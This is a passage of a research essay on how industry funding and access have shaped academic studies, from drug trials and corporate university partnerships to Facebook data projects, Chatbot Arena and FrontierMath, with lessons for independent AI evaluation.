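Sponsored results can also come out late. In the mid-1990s, David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed 3,394 life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, and 2,167 replied. About 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for a patent, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of results they didn't want known. About 9% had refused to share results with other university scientists.

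Blumenthal (1997) concluded that withholding results was not widespread among scientists, but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial faculty. After adjusting for other differences, scientists in a research relationship with a company had 1.34 times the odds of a long publication delay, and those commercialising their own work had 3.15 times the odds. A scientist's own business interests predicted delay much better than a sponsor did. In AI research, a professor with a start-up may likewise have more reason to delay publishing a result than a colleague with $5,000 of API credits.

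Blumenthal and colleagues also asked scientists how they chose their topics, and reported the answers in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1996. Among faculty with industry funding, 35% said commercial considerations had influenced their choice, compared with 14% of those without it. Critics of AI partnerships worry about this kind of influence, but commercially minded scientists are also more likely to attract company money in the first place, so the funding may not explain the whole difference. Faculty with industry funding also published more than their colleagues, though those who got over two-thirds of their support from companies published less than those with a smaller share.

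The same lead researcher surveyed more than 1,800 life scientists in 2000 and published the results in 2006. According to HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*, 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists said they had withheld data. Scientists with ties to industry beyond research funding were more likely to report withholding. The earlier survey's figure was 9%, but its questions were different, so the two surveys don't show that secrecy had quadrupled. Both surveys probably understate withholding, because they relied on scientists to admit to something their colleagues would disapprove of.

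### What medical schools would sign

By 2005, most American medical schools refused to let a sponsor suppress an unfavorable result. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed the administrators who negotiated the schools' contracts for clinical trials, and more than 85% said they would reject a clause that let the sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. The survey approached 122 schools, four of which did no clinical research, and 107 replied, according to the blog post *A Troubling Study of the Contracts Between Medical Schools and Corporate Research* (2005).

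They agreed much less about clauses that gave the sponsor influence over a paper without a veto.

| Clause in a trial contract | Would allow it | Would not | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor drafts the manuscript | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| The sponsor inserts its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Researchers may not share the data with others after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

Half the schools would let the company that made a drug write the first draft of the paper about it. The researchers could change the draft, but the company would already have decided which results to put first and how to describe them. Croasdale (2005) reported in *Drug trial agreements called into question* that many schools made concessions to win sponsors' money.

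The survey by Mello and colleagues asked administrators what they would accept but did not examine the contracts themselves, which the researchers could not do, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*. An earlier study by Duke University researchers looked at what agreements required. Duke Health reported that at the typical medical school, only 1% of agreements for multisite trials guaranteed authors access to all of the trial's data, compared with 50% at the schools that coordinated such trials. Many authors were therefore free to publish results but had no contractual right to check all the data behind them.

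### The thyroid study that Boots held up

In 1987, Flint Laboratories made Synthroid, the leading drug for an underactive thyroid. Under a contract that year at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the company, which soon became part of the British company Boots, paid clinical pharmacist Betty Dong about $250,000 to compare Synthroid with three cheaper versions of the same hormone. The contract said the data were "not to be published or otherwise released" without the company's written consent, a clause that more than 85% of schools would reject in 2005.

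Dong finished the study in 1990 and found that the four products were equivalent for most patients. This finding threatened Synthroid's higher price, which depended on doctors' belief that the others were less reliable. Boots spent years attacking the study's methods. The Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) nevertheless accepted Dong's paper and planned to publish it in January 1995.

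Boots then threatened to sue. University lawyers told the researchers they would have to defend themselves without the university's help, so Dong withdrew the paper. Meanwhile, a Boots employee published an analysis of the same data that reached the opposite conclusion. JAMA published Dong's paper in April 1997, after newspaper coverage and pressure from the government's drug regulator persuaded the company to give way. Dong and colleagues estimated that switching to the cheaper products could save American patients $356 million a year.

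The paper came out 27 months late. If an AI developer replaced its model every 120 days, it would release six or seven new ones in that time, and a test of the original would be mainly of historical interest. The university already had a policy against sponsor vetoes when the contract went through, but the policy could only work if someone read the clause and objected to it.

In another dispute at UCSF a few years later, the researchers had a better contract, which protected their right to publish. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* mentions a company's attempts to block a paper that found its HIV vaccine no better than a placebo. The company also sought millions of dollars from the university and its researcher, James Kahn. The contract didn't prevent the dispute, but it helped the researchers win, and the paper appeared in JAMA in 2000.

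Both disputes became public, but if other researchers read a similar consent clause and gave up quietly, nobody would have written about them.

### Coca-Cola's agreements

Public records requests are one way to look for contracts that never led to a scandal. *Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) examined Coca-Cola's agreements with researchers. Between 2015 and 2018, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know sent 129 requests to public bodies in five countries. The 87,013 pages it received included only five research agreements, all with public universities (Louisiana State, South Carolina, Toronto and Washington).

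Coca-Cola had promised that the researchers it funded would have full control over their studies and that it would have no right to prevent publication. The contracts were mostly consistent with the promise about publication. Researchers could reject the company's comments on a draft unless the comments concerned confidential information. At the University of South Carolina, Coca-Cola could delay a paper by up to 120 days to file a patent or protect its proprietary interests.

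The rules on ending a study were more worrying. Coca-Cola could end the South Carolina agreement on 15 days' notice without giving a reason. Under one Louisiana State agreement, for a study of sports drinks and exercise in the heat, researchers had to stop work if the agreement was ended and hand over everything, including unfinished work. They also needed the company's written approval to publish anything before they delivered their final report. If early results looked bad for Coca-Cola, it could in theory have cancelled the study and taken the data, even without the power to veto the paper.

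Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used its power in this way. The company did drop a programme on healthy living at South Carolina, apparently without telling the researchers why, but nothing linked the decision to bad results. This finding deserves some weight because the team had no wish to protect Coca-Cola. One member, Ruskin, was co-director of U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on the food industry. But five contracts are a small sample, some universities redacted documents or never replied, and a threat made by telephone would leave no written record. When The BMJ (2019) reported on the study, Coca-Cola repeated that it had no right to prevent publication.

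A researcher can sometimes get a contract clause changed easily, as one email exchange shows. Coca-Cola's draft agreement with Toronto would have let the company approve or reject any communication that discussed the grant or mentioned Coca-Cola's name. John Sievenpiper, the professor involved, complained that this was "very restrictive for being an 'unrestricted grant'". After some discussion, Coca-Cola agreed that both sides would consult each other in good faith instead. Sievenpiper's existing relationship with the company may have helped.

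Papers from a South Carolina study of energy and weight gain also described Coca-Cola's funding as an "unrestricted research grant". The university's head of research compliance wrote in an email that the studies were not unrestricted, and that some agreements gave Coca-Cola a substantial say in how researchers ran the work and handled the results, but readers could not have known this from the papers.

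Steele and colleagues therefore want journals to make authors attach their funding agreements. AI evaluators could do the same with almost no effort. Readers can't tell from an acknowledgement thanking OpenAI for credits whether OpenAI chose the project or could have cut off the credits halfway through.

### Berkeley and Novartis

Coca-Cola paid for particular studies, but Novartis, a Swiss drug and agriculture company, made an agreement with a whole department. In 1998 it promised the Department of Plant and Microbial Biology at the University of California, Berkeley, $5 million a year for five years. Faculty in the department competed for the money, and a five-member committee made the awards. Novartis held two of the seats and professors held the other three.

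The company also gave Berkeley access to its research resources. In return, it got the first right to negotiate for 30% to 40% of the department's discoveries, according to California Healthline's *NOVARTIS*. Rudy and Ten Eyck (2006), in *Institutional and/versus commercial media coverage*, explain that the two sides based this share on how much of the department's research money came from Novartis. If the company supplied a third of the money, it could have first claim on a third of the patents. Those could include patents on work that other funders had paid for, unless the funder had ruled this out. A company could therefore get an early look at taxpayer-funded discoveries.

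Critics expected Berkeley's deal with Novartis to corrupt the department's science. Berkeley asked a team from Michigan State University to investigate, and its ten researchers spent more than two years on the review and found little direct harm. Gutierrez and Altieri (2004), two faculty members who opposed the deal, acknowledged in *Reflections on the Berkeley-Novartis report* the reviewers' assurance that it had "minimal direct impacts on the university".

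The students' experience supports this. Novartis had the right to review papers by graduate students and postdocs before publication, and delays could have hurt many of them. Yet Kreeger's *University Bargains with Students' Rights* reported that many students said the company had never interfered with their papers or slowed their work. After the five years, Syngenta, which had taken over Novartis's crop business, chose not to renew. The company had therefore not gained control of the department, and it did not find the department valuable enough to keep funding.

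So little went wrong partly because Novartis wanted discoveries it could license, so it had nothing to gain from stopping good research. Most basic plant genetics research couldn't have embarrassed the company anyway. The deal also attracted so much attention that trying to suppress a paper would have been very risky.

The damage to relations within the university was much greater. The faculty negotiators signed confidentiality agreements, and nobody consulted the students whose work the company would review. Kreeger reported lasting anger and confusion among them. The deal also split the department's college. The dean had arranged for the college to keep an unusually large share of the overhead payments and spend it for everyone's benefit, so professors in other departments felt that outsiders would see them as compromised by an agreement they had not helped negotiate.

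Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist in one of those other departments, was among the deal's best-known critics. In 2001 he had co-written a disputed paper in Nature, which reported that genes from genetically modified crops had spread to native maize in Mexico. Berkeley denied him tenure in late 2003, although his department, the dean and 14 outside referees had all supported it. The Michigan State team took no position on whether Chapela deserved tenure, but wrote that "there is little doubt" that Berkeley's relationship with Novartis was a factor in the decision, according to an article republished by the farm news website CropChoice.

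Berkeley later reversed the decision, as CAUT's *Berkeley reverses tenure denial of outspoken university critic* reports. Chapela admitted he had no direct evidence of what had happened, and the weaknesses other scientists saw in the maize paper could also have counted against him. Still, if the reviewers were right, the most serious harm from the Novartis deal was to Chapela, who took none of its money.

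The reviewers advised Berkeley to avoid agreements that covered whole departments or large groups of researchers. That advice would rule out many of today's AI partnerships, which cover whole universities.

### BP's energy institute

In 2007 the oil company BP agreed to a much larger deal with Berkeley, the neighbouring Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Illinois. BP would spend $500 million over ten years on an Energy Biosciences Institute to look for better biofuels. While the deal was under discussion, Berkeley's faculty senate voted down an amendment that would have recommended considering the Michigan State team's advice, according to an account on the website of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposed the deal.

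Berkeley had less bargaining power this time. The plant biologists had invited companies to bid for a partnership, but BP made the universities compete and chose the winners from five proposals, according to Berkeley Lab. OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium resembles the BP case in that OpenAI decided which universities to approach.

BP's control seems to have grown during the negotiations. The San Francisco Chronicle's *BP research partnership contract is finally signed* reported that the universities' first plan gave the company two of the five seats on the governing board, but the signed contract gave it four of eight. BP could therefore block the open research plan, which the board had to approve. Robert Sanders, a Berkeley spokesman, said the company felt it needed "a measure of control" in return for half a billion dollars. A separate committee with an academic majority would select the research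 projects, according to a news report that Consumer Watchdog republished.

The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Berkeley's Pact With BP for Research Institute Gives Company Favorable Terms* describes an unusual cap of $100,000 a year on what BP would pay for a licence, except for breakthroughs. Berkeley defended the cap by pointing out that only about 4% of the university system's patents earned more than that. The cap makes sense for an ordinary patent, but the university was giving up some of the income from the few that might have been worth a lot.

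Nearly a third of BP's money was for confidential research, which only BP's own staff, consultants and agents would do, in laboratories they rented next to the open ones. Academics could therefore take part in the institute without accepting BP's secrecy rules. An AI company could set up something similar, with its own employees handling confidential model details in one building and university evaluators publishing freely from another. But the evaluators would learn less about the model. BP's arrangement also always carried a risk that ideas would pass from the open laboratories to the closed ones and never come back.

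### Is an AI evaluation more like a drug trial?

The drug trials suggest that company money can considerably affect published results, though the Novartis case suggests it can also leave most papers unaffected. A test of a donor's AI model resembles both cases in some ways.

| | Company-sponsored drug trial | Novartis's support for a department | Test of a donor's AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the results hurt the funder's sales? | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
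| Who usually designs the study? | Often the company | The professor | The professor |
| How easily could others repeat it? | It would take new patients and often years | It depends on the experiment | Often within days, while the model is available |
| Can outsiders count the unpublished studies? | Partly, from trial registries | Hardly ever | Hardly ever |

The first row matters most. Novartis had little to fear from plant biologists because they weren't testing its products. If a hundred computer scientists at a NextGenAI university published freely about medical imaging and rare books, that would be equally weak evidence that a colleague could publish freely after testing OpenAI's newest model for dangerous chemistry instructions. The closest equivalent to that colleague at Berkeley was probably Chapela, whose maize research concerned the kind of product Novartis sold.

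Researchers who test AI models also make choices that resemble the choice of dose. Suppose a lab has free credits from one developer and pays cash for everyone else's models. To save money, it runs the donor's newest model with the longest reasoning time and a rival's older, cheaper model on its basic setting. The donor's model then scores 80% and the rival's 65%. Nobody at the donor asked for this, and a peer reviewer might well accept budget as the reason, but the comparison would be as unfair as testing a full dose of one drug against half a dose of another.

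In safety tests, free credits could have the opposite effect. If a model does something dangerous on 1% of tasks, a lab that can afford 500 tasks will probably see it about five times, while one that can afford only 50 will probably miss it. A lab with free credits might therefore find more dangerous behaviour in the donor's model than in other companies' models. Drug companies face less of this problem because they usually decide how large the trial will be.

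The drug company's role in the design is probably the biggest reason not to apply Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 to AI. A company that sponsors a trial often chooses the question, the rival drug and the dose, and at half of the medical schools in Mello's survey it could also have written the first draft. A professor with API credits usually makes these decisions alone, so credits with no conditions probably have a smaller effect than trial sponsorship. The effect is probably somewhere in between when the company helps choose the projects, as OpenAI did at Michigan.

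A biased AI test is also easier to correct. Another lab could repeat the Vietnamese chemistry test for about $150, if the developer's terms allowed it, while repeating Dong's thyroid study would require recruiting new patients. But other labs can't check a result that depends on special access, such as a Transluce test of a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

Medicine has a better way to find unpublished studies. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, so outsiders can look for registered trials that never produced a paper. Universities could ask evaluators who use a company's credits to register their tests in the same way. If evaluators then abandoned a test of the company's model, there would at least be a record of its date and title. No one could find even that much about an abandoned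 study in Coca-Cola's 87,013 pages.

For professors who don't test AI, the Novartis case is the better guide. A partnership may have no effect on their papers but still affect who makes decisions at the university and how colleagues treat the partnership's critics. For example, the faculty senate complained about a lack of consultation over the University of California's OpenAI licence, not about interference with research.

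## What happened when researchers depended on the companies they studied

People who study a social media platform often can't check the company's findings independently, because only the company has full records of what its users saw. A scientist who doubts a drug company's trial, by contrast, can buy the drug and test it again. Evaluators who test a developer's model with that developer's credits are in much the same position as the platform researchers, because one company both supplies their access and is the subject of their research.

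### Late and faulty data from Facebook

In 2018 Facebook promised to give academics data through a new body called Social Science One. The data would show how people viewed and shared links on Facebook. Philanthropic funders paid for the research, but the academics could do little until Facebook sent the data.

By August 2019, the delays had made some approved projects difficult or impossible to complete. The funders recommended winding down the project unless Facebook delivered the data by September 30, according to the Social Science Research Council, which handled the grants (SSRC, 2019). Facebook missed the deadline. In December, European advisers and the co-chairs of Social Science One wrote that scholars had received only a reduced dataset of very little scientific value, and that funders had begun to withdraw. The full dataset came out in February 2020. The project had processed about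 an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of raw data to make it (Price, 2020, *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*).

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out Americans with no detectable political leaning, who made up about half of its US users. Academics had been working with the data for two years by then (Alba, 2021, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*). Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with figures Facebook had published on its top posts (ETCentric, *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*). Giglietto was one of the advisers who had signed the 2019 complaint, which warned that all findings would rest on trust in the platforms' data and called for independent auditors to check it.

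At least one finding still held after the correction. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, had already argued that the dataset exaggerated how much fake news people read on Facebook. It covered only links shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news was more likely than other links to reach that threshold. Fake news made up 7% of clicks in December 2018 in the corrected data, down from 10% in the original. The figure was 2.5% in a more representative sample from Nielsen, a market research company, so the corrected data exaggerated fake news about threefold, compared with fourfold before. Facebook's error had made the company look worse than it was, which suggests an honest mistake.

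### The Ad Observatory

Researchers can rely less on a company's data by collecting data from users. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the Ad Observatory at New York University (NYU), a private university. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw. ProPublica journalists had built an earlier version, which helped reveal that some political ads came from untraceable buyers and others were scams containing malware, according to The Markup. Facebook blocked that version from collecting data on ad targeting in 2019, and the NYU team launched its own tool in March 2020.

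In early August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Clark (2021) said that the project had collected data by unauthorised means and that Facebook had acted to protect users' privacy in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Within days, Levine (2021), who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau, objected in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, telling Facebook's chief executive that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook had by then acknowledged that the order didn't require it to disable the accounts.

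Edelson said the suspensions came hours after the team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Flux (2021) reported that they also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who used the project's data. Shortly before the 2020 election, about nine months earlier, Facebook had already demanded that the team stop, so the new topic may have had nothing to do with the suspensions, though the timing looks bad for the company. Edelson also argued that the tool collected data without consent only from advertisers, whose ads were public anyway. She believed Facebook was making an example of the team, according to The Next Web (2021).

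Facebook offered researchers an official source of advertising data. A Princeton team had been trying to get access since March 2021 to study political ads in the 2020 election. *Facebook's Illusory Promise of Transparency*, by Papakyriakopoulos, Gorham and colleagues, reports that Facebook called its contract "strictly non-negotiable" and said the FTC had mandated it. The company later conceded that the contract was a business decision.

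The contract let Facebook review papers and remove confidential information. The researchers asked whether confidential information could include the way Facebook's tools had targeted political ads, which was the subject of their study. They got no answer and abandoned the project, according to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*. They then found out that researchers on another project had persuaded Facebook to leave the clause out, so the terms were more negotiable than the company had told them.

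Abandoned studies rarely leave a record, but the Princeton team explained publicly what it had wanted to study and why it stopped.

### The Meta election studies

Facebook (now Meta) offered much better terms to academics studying its effects on the 2020 US election. Facebook (2020) named 17 outside researchers, five of them at American public universities. Two of the 17, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose the other 15. Facebook could review papers to remove confidential or personal information, but it couldn't reject them. The researchers took no pay from the company and registered their plans in advance so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result.

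The academics also had final say over the analysis and text of each paper, according to *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). In that study, the team offered users $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election and compared them with people who stayed off for one week. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online, but had almost no effect on polarisation.

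No university could have run this experiment on its own, since Meta had to place the invitations in users' feeds, deactivate their accounts and supply records of their activity.

The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta researchers and academic team staff. In an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner called the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't think other collaborations should copy the project, because it had "independence by permission from Meta". The interview also covers Wagner's four conditions for independent research on platforms, each of which has a rough equivalent in testing a closed AI model.

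| Wagner's condition | What happened at Meta | Equivalent in a test of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| The study doesn't rely wholly on the company's money | Meta paid for the study, but not for the academics' time | The developer supplies all the credits |
| Researchers have the raw data | Meta's staff handled it, while the academics checked code and watched shared screens | The developer's staff run the tests and pass on the results |
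| Researchers can learn from insiders how the platform works | They learned a lot, but perhaps only what they knew to ask about | Engineers answer questions about the model but volunteer little |
| Researchers can decide which work comes first | The two sides agreed on an order that Meta had guided | The developer suggests which risks to test first |

The academics could have become temporary Meta employees to get the raw data, but they refused because they wanted to remain fully independent. As a result, they depended on Meta for any work that required the raw data. A university evaluator who joins a team inside an AI company makes the opposite choice, accepting the company's confidentiality rules in exchange for access.

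Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't mention anything the academics hadn't asked about. One team wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team in the project had. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or Meta had held something back.

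Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. The first headlines were therefore mostly good for the company. The recommendation had an innocent explanation, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But the team could have started with a broader study of what people saw on Facebook. Its lead author, an assistant professor, needed the paper for a tenure case.

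Meta's firmest limit was on what the academics could try. They could switch people to a chronological feed or pay them to leave, but Meta wouldn't let them invent new feed designs that might reduce polarisation. They were free to report whatever they found, but only about the changes Meta was willing to test. Wagner concluded in print that "independence by permission is not independent at all", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*

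That description seems too strong for studies in which academics controlled the analysis and could publish any result. It fits the whole arrangement better, because nobody else could run the experiments that Meta had turned down.

### Disputes over the findings

When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Meta publicised them as evidence in its favour. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence" that the main features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The academics disagreed with this interpretation, Tech Policy Press reported, as did the journal Science. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected.

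Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed the academics' "full operational and intellectual independence". In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger joked that you could tell they were independent because Meta's press release used the word "independent" 18 times. Companies benefit from such research partly because readers trust it more than the companies' own research. If a university lab used OpenAI's credits to test ChatGPT and published a favourable result, OpenAI could advertise the result much more widely than the lab could explain its limits.

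A more serious dispute concerned Facebook's feed during one of the experiments. From September to December 2020, Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with Facebook's usual one, in which an algorithm ranks the posts. The usual feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to that feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes.

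Bagchi and colleagues, most of them at the public University of Massachusetts Amherst, used a separate dataset to estimate the changes' effect. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period when the changes could have affected it.

As a rough calculation, if users of the chronological feed saw 100 untrustworthy posts, users of the ranked feed would have seen about 59 in the same amount of reading. Without a 24% drop, they would have seen about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). Facebook's algorithm would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%. These figures are only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods don't match exactly.

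The journal's editors wrote an editorial about the criticism because they wanted to attach a more prominent caveat to the paper, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Nobody has shown that Meta changed the feed to influence the study, and the company had an obvious reason to limit false claims after an election. But Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could change its product to look better while researchers were studying it.

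Bagchi and colleagues could check the result because they had the data that Facebook had shared, with delays and errors, through Social Science One. Their university paid for much of the work, and Meta didn't review the paper. But Facebook hasn't updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to check a newer experiment the same way.

Researchers also disputed a finding that didn't help Meta. Another of the first four papers concluded that Facebook's algorithm increased political segregation in the news people saw, but *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in Science, argued that the evidence didn't support this. Papers from the project are still appearing. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) published *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* in March, more than five years after the election.

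### Undisclosed ties and the choice of topics

The terms of the Meta project were public, but many researchers don't disclose their ties to the industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, by Bak-Coleman and three colleagues, examined 295 papers in Science, Nature and related journals. It checked whether any author had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or written a paper with their employees. Of the papers examined, 49% had such a tie, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

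The definition is broad. A paper about Facebook would count if one of its ten authors had written something with a Microsoft employee three years earlier, and some authors with such ties may reasonably have seen no conflict. But the search also missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the public data with journal editors' CVs, the public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

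The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Almost all authors with six or more of the papers had a tie to a company, as did a third of the academic editors. Even a researcher with no company ties who criticised a platform might therefore have a paper reviewed by people who worked with that platform.

Two of the study's authors belong to a research centre at the University of Washington, a public university. They disclosed that the centre has received funding and cloud credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies they studied. At least some researchers with this kind of support therefore do publish work that criticises the industry.

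Company support could change which questions researchers ask or which answers they report to the same question. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found some evidence of the first effect and didn't test for the second. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which often tests how users respond to false headlines, and much rarer in research on how the platforms themselves work. But companies may have supported researchers who already preferred to study why people share misinformation, so the support didn't necessarily change what anyone chose to study.

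Industry ties are also common in AI research. Abdalla and Abdalla looked at AI faculty at four universities, including two public ones, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 83 people whose funding they could determine, 48 had received money from a large technology company at some point in their careers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. They also found the share of papers with an industry co-author at leading AI conferences rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

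These figures make it plausible that companies influence what AI researchers study, since anyone who wants to study the largest models has to study a company's. They don't show whether funded researchers report more favourable results. To find out, someone could collect published scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and compare those from teams that had the developer's credits with those from teams that paid for access. A gap of a few points in the developer's favour, repeated across many models, would be good evidence that the credits bias results. But if AI researchers disclose their ties to companies as rarely as social media researchers do, many papers would end up in the wrong group.

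### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as a project at Berkeley, and became the best-known ranking of AI models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. On the scale it uses, the chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

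A model with a 70-point lead should win about 60% of the time. The site needs companies to supply their newest models, and the companies want a high rank and a record of what people ask.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes and 243 models, and concluded that Chatbot Arena had favoured a few large companies. These companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

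Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score can raise that score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a score with a random error of about 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true one. The real versions would have differed, so part of the advantage comes from finding a better model, and new votes after release should gradually correct the rest. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

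The large companies also received more of the site's data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. To estimate how much this could help, Singh and colleagues varied the data's share of a model's training mix. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company could therefore climb the ranking by learning what the site's visitors like, without making its model much better at anything else.

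The site had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, though its official list of retired models named only 47. The scoring formula assumes that models have faced comparable opponents and questions, so removing so many can make the remaining scores less reliable.

The paper's lead authors work at Cohere, which makes models that compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study because the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They disclosed this, and their co-authors included academics at Princeton, Stanford and the University of Washington. The site's organisers disputed the findings. They said that they had publicly described private testing since March 2024, that any company could submit more models, and that it made no sense to show scores for models the public couldn't use.

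The reply is reasonable about unreleased models, but it doesn't explain why a company should be allowed to choose among 27 private scores. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting private tests to perhaps three versions at a time. They also thought the problems might have grown gradually, as the organisers made one concession after another to large companies. Dependence probably affects most evaluators this way. They grant each favour because it seems worth it to get the next important model, without anyone deciding to rig the ranking.

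In 2025 the project became a company, now called Arena. Its early investors included the University of California's investment office, so a public university system has a financial interest in a business that ranks AI models.

Arena now funds academics itself. *Supporting Independent Research in AI Evaluation* offers tenure-track faculty at American universities up to $50,000 a project, and sometimes access to Arena's data, for research on topics including ranking methods and safety. Arena says it wants to "support—not direct" this research, and encourages researchers to share their work in the usual academic ways. A professor could probably use the money to write another critical paper about leaderboards. But the most useful data for such a paper would be Arena's own, which it provides under separate agreements with conditions on use. Singh and colleagues assembled their data from public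 datasets, the records of Cohere's own models, and votes they collected from the site.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. The leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. A month later, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark (Fortune, 2025). Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either.

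Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the questions and almost all the solutions. Epoch can test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it can't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score.

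Epoch gave two slightly different explanations of why the mathematicians didn't know about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and wrote that the contract had limited what Epoch could say. Epoch later said the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Both could be true if the contract let Epoch mention a sponsor privately but not name OpenAI publicly. In that case, the contract would explain Epoch's public silence, but Epoch would be responsible for not telling the contributors.

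Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept this promise, it could have used the problems to compare several versions of a model and release the one with the best score, much as Meta could on Chatbot Arena. There is no evidence that it did. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without an independent test, according to The Decoder.

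For that purpose, Epoch was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. A set this small can reveal only a large difference in scores. If a model's true success rate is 25%, the standard error on 50 problems is about 6 percentage points, so its score could easily fall anywhere from 13% to 37% by chance. A drop from 25% on the problems OpenAI had seen to 5% on the others would look very suspicious, but a drop to 18% would not.

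Epoch promised to tell future contributors about a sponsor's funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. In April 2025 it tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 and reported a score of about 10%, an unflattering result for the company that had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI's earlier figure could still have been correct, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and Epoch had since updated the benchmark. Supporters of partnerships could fairly cite this as an example of what good terms allow, since Epoch had kept the right to publish its own tests.

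### Which constraints appeared

Contracts caused the best-documented problems. Facebook's review clause led the Princeton team to give up its study, and OpenAI's agreement kept the company's name out of the FrontierMath announcement. A university can look for both kinds of clause before it signs a contract.

There is weaker evidence that fear of being cut off leads other researchers to change their plans. The Ad Observatory case shows that a company can cut off researchers during critical work, so others have good reason to worry, and Edelson thought some would. But nobody has measured how many changed their plans after August 2021. Comparing planned and published studies of Facebook from before and after that date might give a rough estimate.

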